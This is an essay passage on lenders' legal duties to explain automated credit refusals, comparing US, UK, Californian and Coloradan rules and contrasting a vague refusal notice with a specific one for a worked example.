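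Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. It must either give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. Shanklin and colleagues read the regulation and the law's purposes as requiring faithful explanations, and this reading is hard to dispute.

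However, even "specific" reasons may tell an applicant little. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "you have not lived at your address long enough". It doesn't have to give a target or say what would have changed the result. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

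In a 2022 circular, the bureau stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its model is too complex to understand. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample form if it doesn't describe the real reason. For example, if a lender uses a model and denies someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough. If it lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" probably isn't either.

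Such guidance is easy to reverse, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single day in May 2025. But the two circulars only interpreted an existing duty. Without them, the statute and the regulation would still require a lender to give specific and accurate reasons.

The bureau's April 2026 changes to Regulation B followed a proposal from November 2025. The proposal dealt with statements that discourage people from applying, credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, where a rule looks neutral but harms one group more than others. The bureau proposed that the Act should no longer cover disparate impact claims. This change would leave the right to reasons in place, since the proposal did not seek to amend the section on refusal notices. But it would weaken the case for relying on outcome audits instead, because lenders would have less legal reason to conduct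 them or act on the results.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Elsewhere, lawmakers have combined these approaches in different ways.

| Place | What the law provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people can get information about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention | The rules cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, and companies have more freedom than under the GDPR to make such decisions |
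| California | Privacy regulations let people ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, with compliance due from January 2027 | Much of the data that banks hold falls under a federal law and outside these regulations |
| Colorado | The AI Act that the state passed in 2024 combined a statement of principal reasons with a chance to correct data and appeal to a person | Legislators reopened and delayed the law before it took effect |

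Colorado's original design came closest to covering all the purposes of an explanation, since it combined the American duty to give reasons with a European-style right of review. The delay suggests that such duties are hard to impose on every industry at once. Credit was an easier starting point because lenders already had records, cut-offs and decades of practice writing refusal letters.

### Two notices for the refused applicant

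Suppose that the refused applicant in the worked example missed a card payment in March and was using 80 per cent of her available credit when she applied, and that the model treats anything above 50 per cent as high. The lender could send her this notice:

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced scoring system considers many factors, including payment history and use of credit. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our lending standards. We encourage you to manage your finances responsibly and to apply again in future.

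Or it could send her this one:

> We refused your loan application on 2 June. A computer model made the decision. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that you would not repay, and we refuse anyone above 27 per cent. Two facts together led to the refusal: your credit file shows a missed card payment in March, and on 1 June you were using 80 per cent of your available credit, where our model counts anything above 50 per cent as high. We would have approved you if either fact had been different and everything else had stayed the same. You can't change a payment you really did miss, but you can pay down your cards. If you are using 50 per cent or less of your credit by 2 December, and nothing else in your application has got worse, we will approve the same loan, even if we have changed our model by then. Both facts came from the credit bureau named below. If either is wrong, you can tell us, and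 we will check it and decide again. You can also tell us anything else you want us to consider. The employee named below will review your case and can overturn the decision.

Everything in the first notice is true, but the lender could send the same notice to everyone it refuses, so she learns nothing from it about her own case.

| Purpose | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Mentions no fact that she could check | Gives both facts, their dates and their source |
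| Contesting the decision | Doesn't reveal what counted against her | Gives the rule and the cut-off, and names a person who can overturn the result |
| Planning | Offers only vague advice | Gives a target, a deadline and a promise |
| Being treated as someone owed reasons | Gives every refused applicant the same text | Answers her question about her own case |

The vague advice could even do harm. Suppose she owes $8,000 across cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If she tries to be responsible by closing an unused card with a $2,000 limit, her utilisation rises from 80 to 100 per cent.

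The first notice would break the American rule, because it gives a failed score and the lender's own standards as the reasons. It would also fail the Court of Justice's test, because she could not work out from it how the lender had used her data. The second notice goes beyond the American minimum. An American lender could probably comply by writing "recent missed payment" and "high use of available credit". Those reasons would help her find an error but not plan her next application.

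The second notice leaves the two reasons unranked because TreeSHAP can reverse their order when someone rearranges the same trees. The statement that either change would have led to approval is true for every arrangement.

The notice still has weaknesses. It gives the model's estimate but no evidence that people with both problems are that likely to default, which is the kind of justification Vredenburgh, Selbst and Barocas ask for. The lender would also have to keep its promise if she met the target by getting a higher credit limit instead of repaying anything.

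### What the user of an opaque model can't promise

The lender can write the second notice with confidence because the credit model has only four possible cases. If the model were large and nobody could read it, some of the notice's sentences would be much harder to justify.

The lender could still write, "If you had been using 50 per cent of your credit, we would have approved you." To check this, it only has to change the record and run the model again. But if it buys its scores from another company, it may be unable to do that. It would then be passing on reasons it can't check, and CK's case shows that the information a bureau gives out can contradict the assessment that led to the refusal.

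"We refused you because of these two facts together" is a stronger claim than "changing either fact would have reversed the decision." A lender may be able to show an applicant that the second is true, but if the model has 300 inputs, the refusal may also have depended on her postcode or the age of her oldest account. To rule this out, the lender would have to prove that the two facts are a sufficient reason, meaning that the model would have refused her whatever the values of the other 298 inputs. A solver can sometimes prove this for boosted trees but seldom for a large neural network.

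A lender that uses an opaque model can't tell people the rule before they apply. With a scorecard, someone can plan a year ahead and check whether the rule treats her the same as her neighbour. Without one, the lender can only answer questions about particular records, and the answers may change when it retrains the model. The lender can promise that it has tested for discrimination and found none, but for the same reason it can't promise that the model never relies on something the lender would be ashamed to put in a letter to an applicant.

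The lender can still promise to correct wrong data, to let a person overturn the result, and to honour its advice until December. Keeping these promises takes staff and money, but it doesn't require understanding the model.
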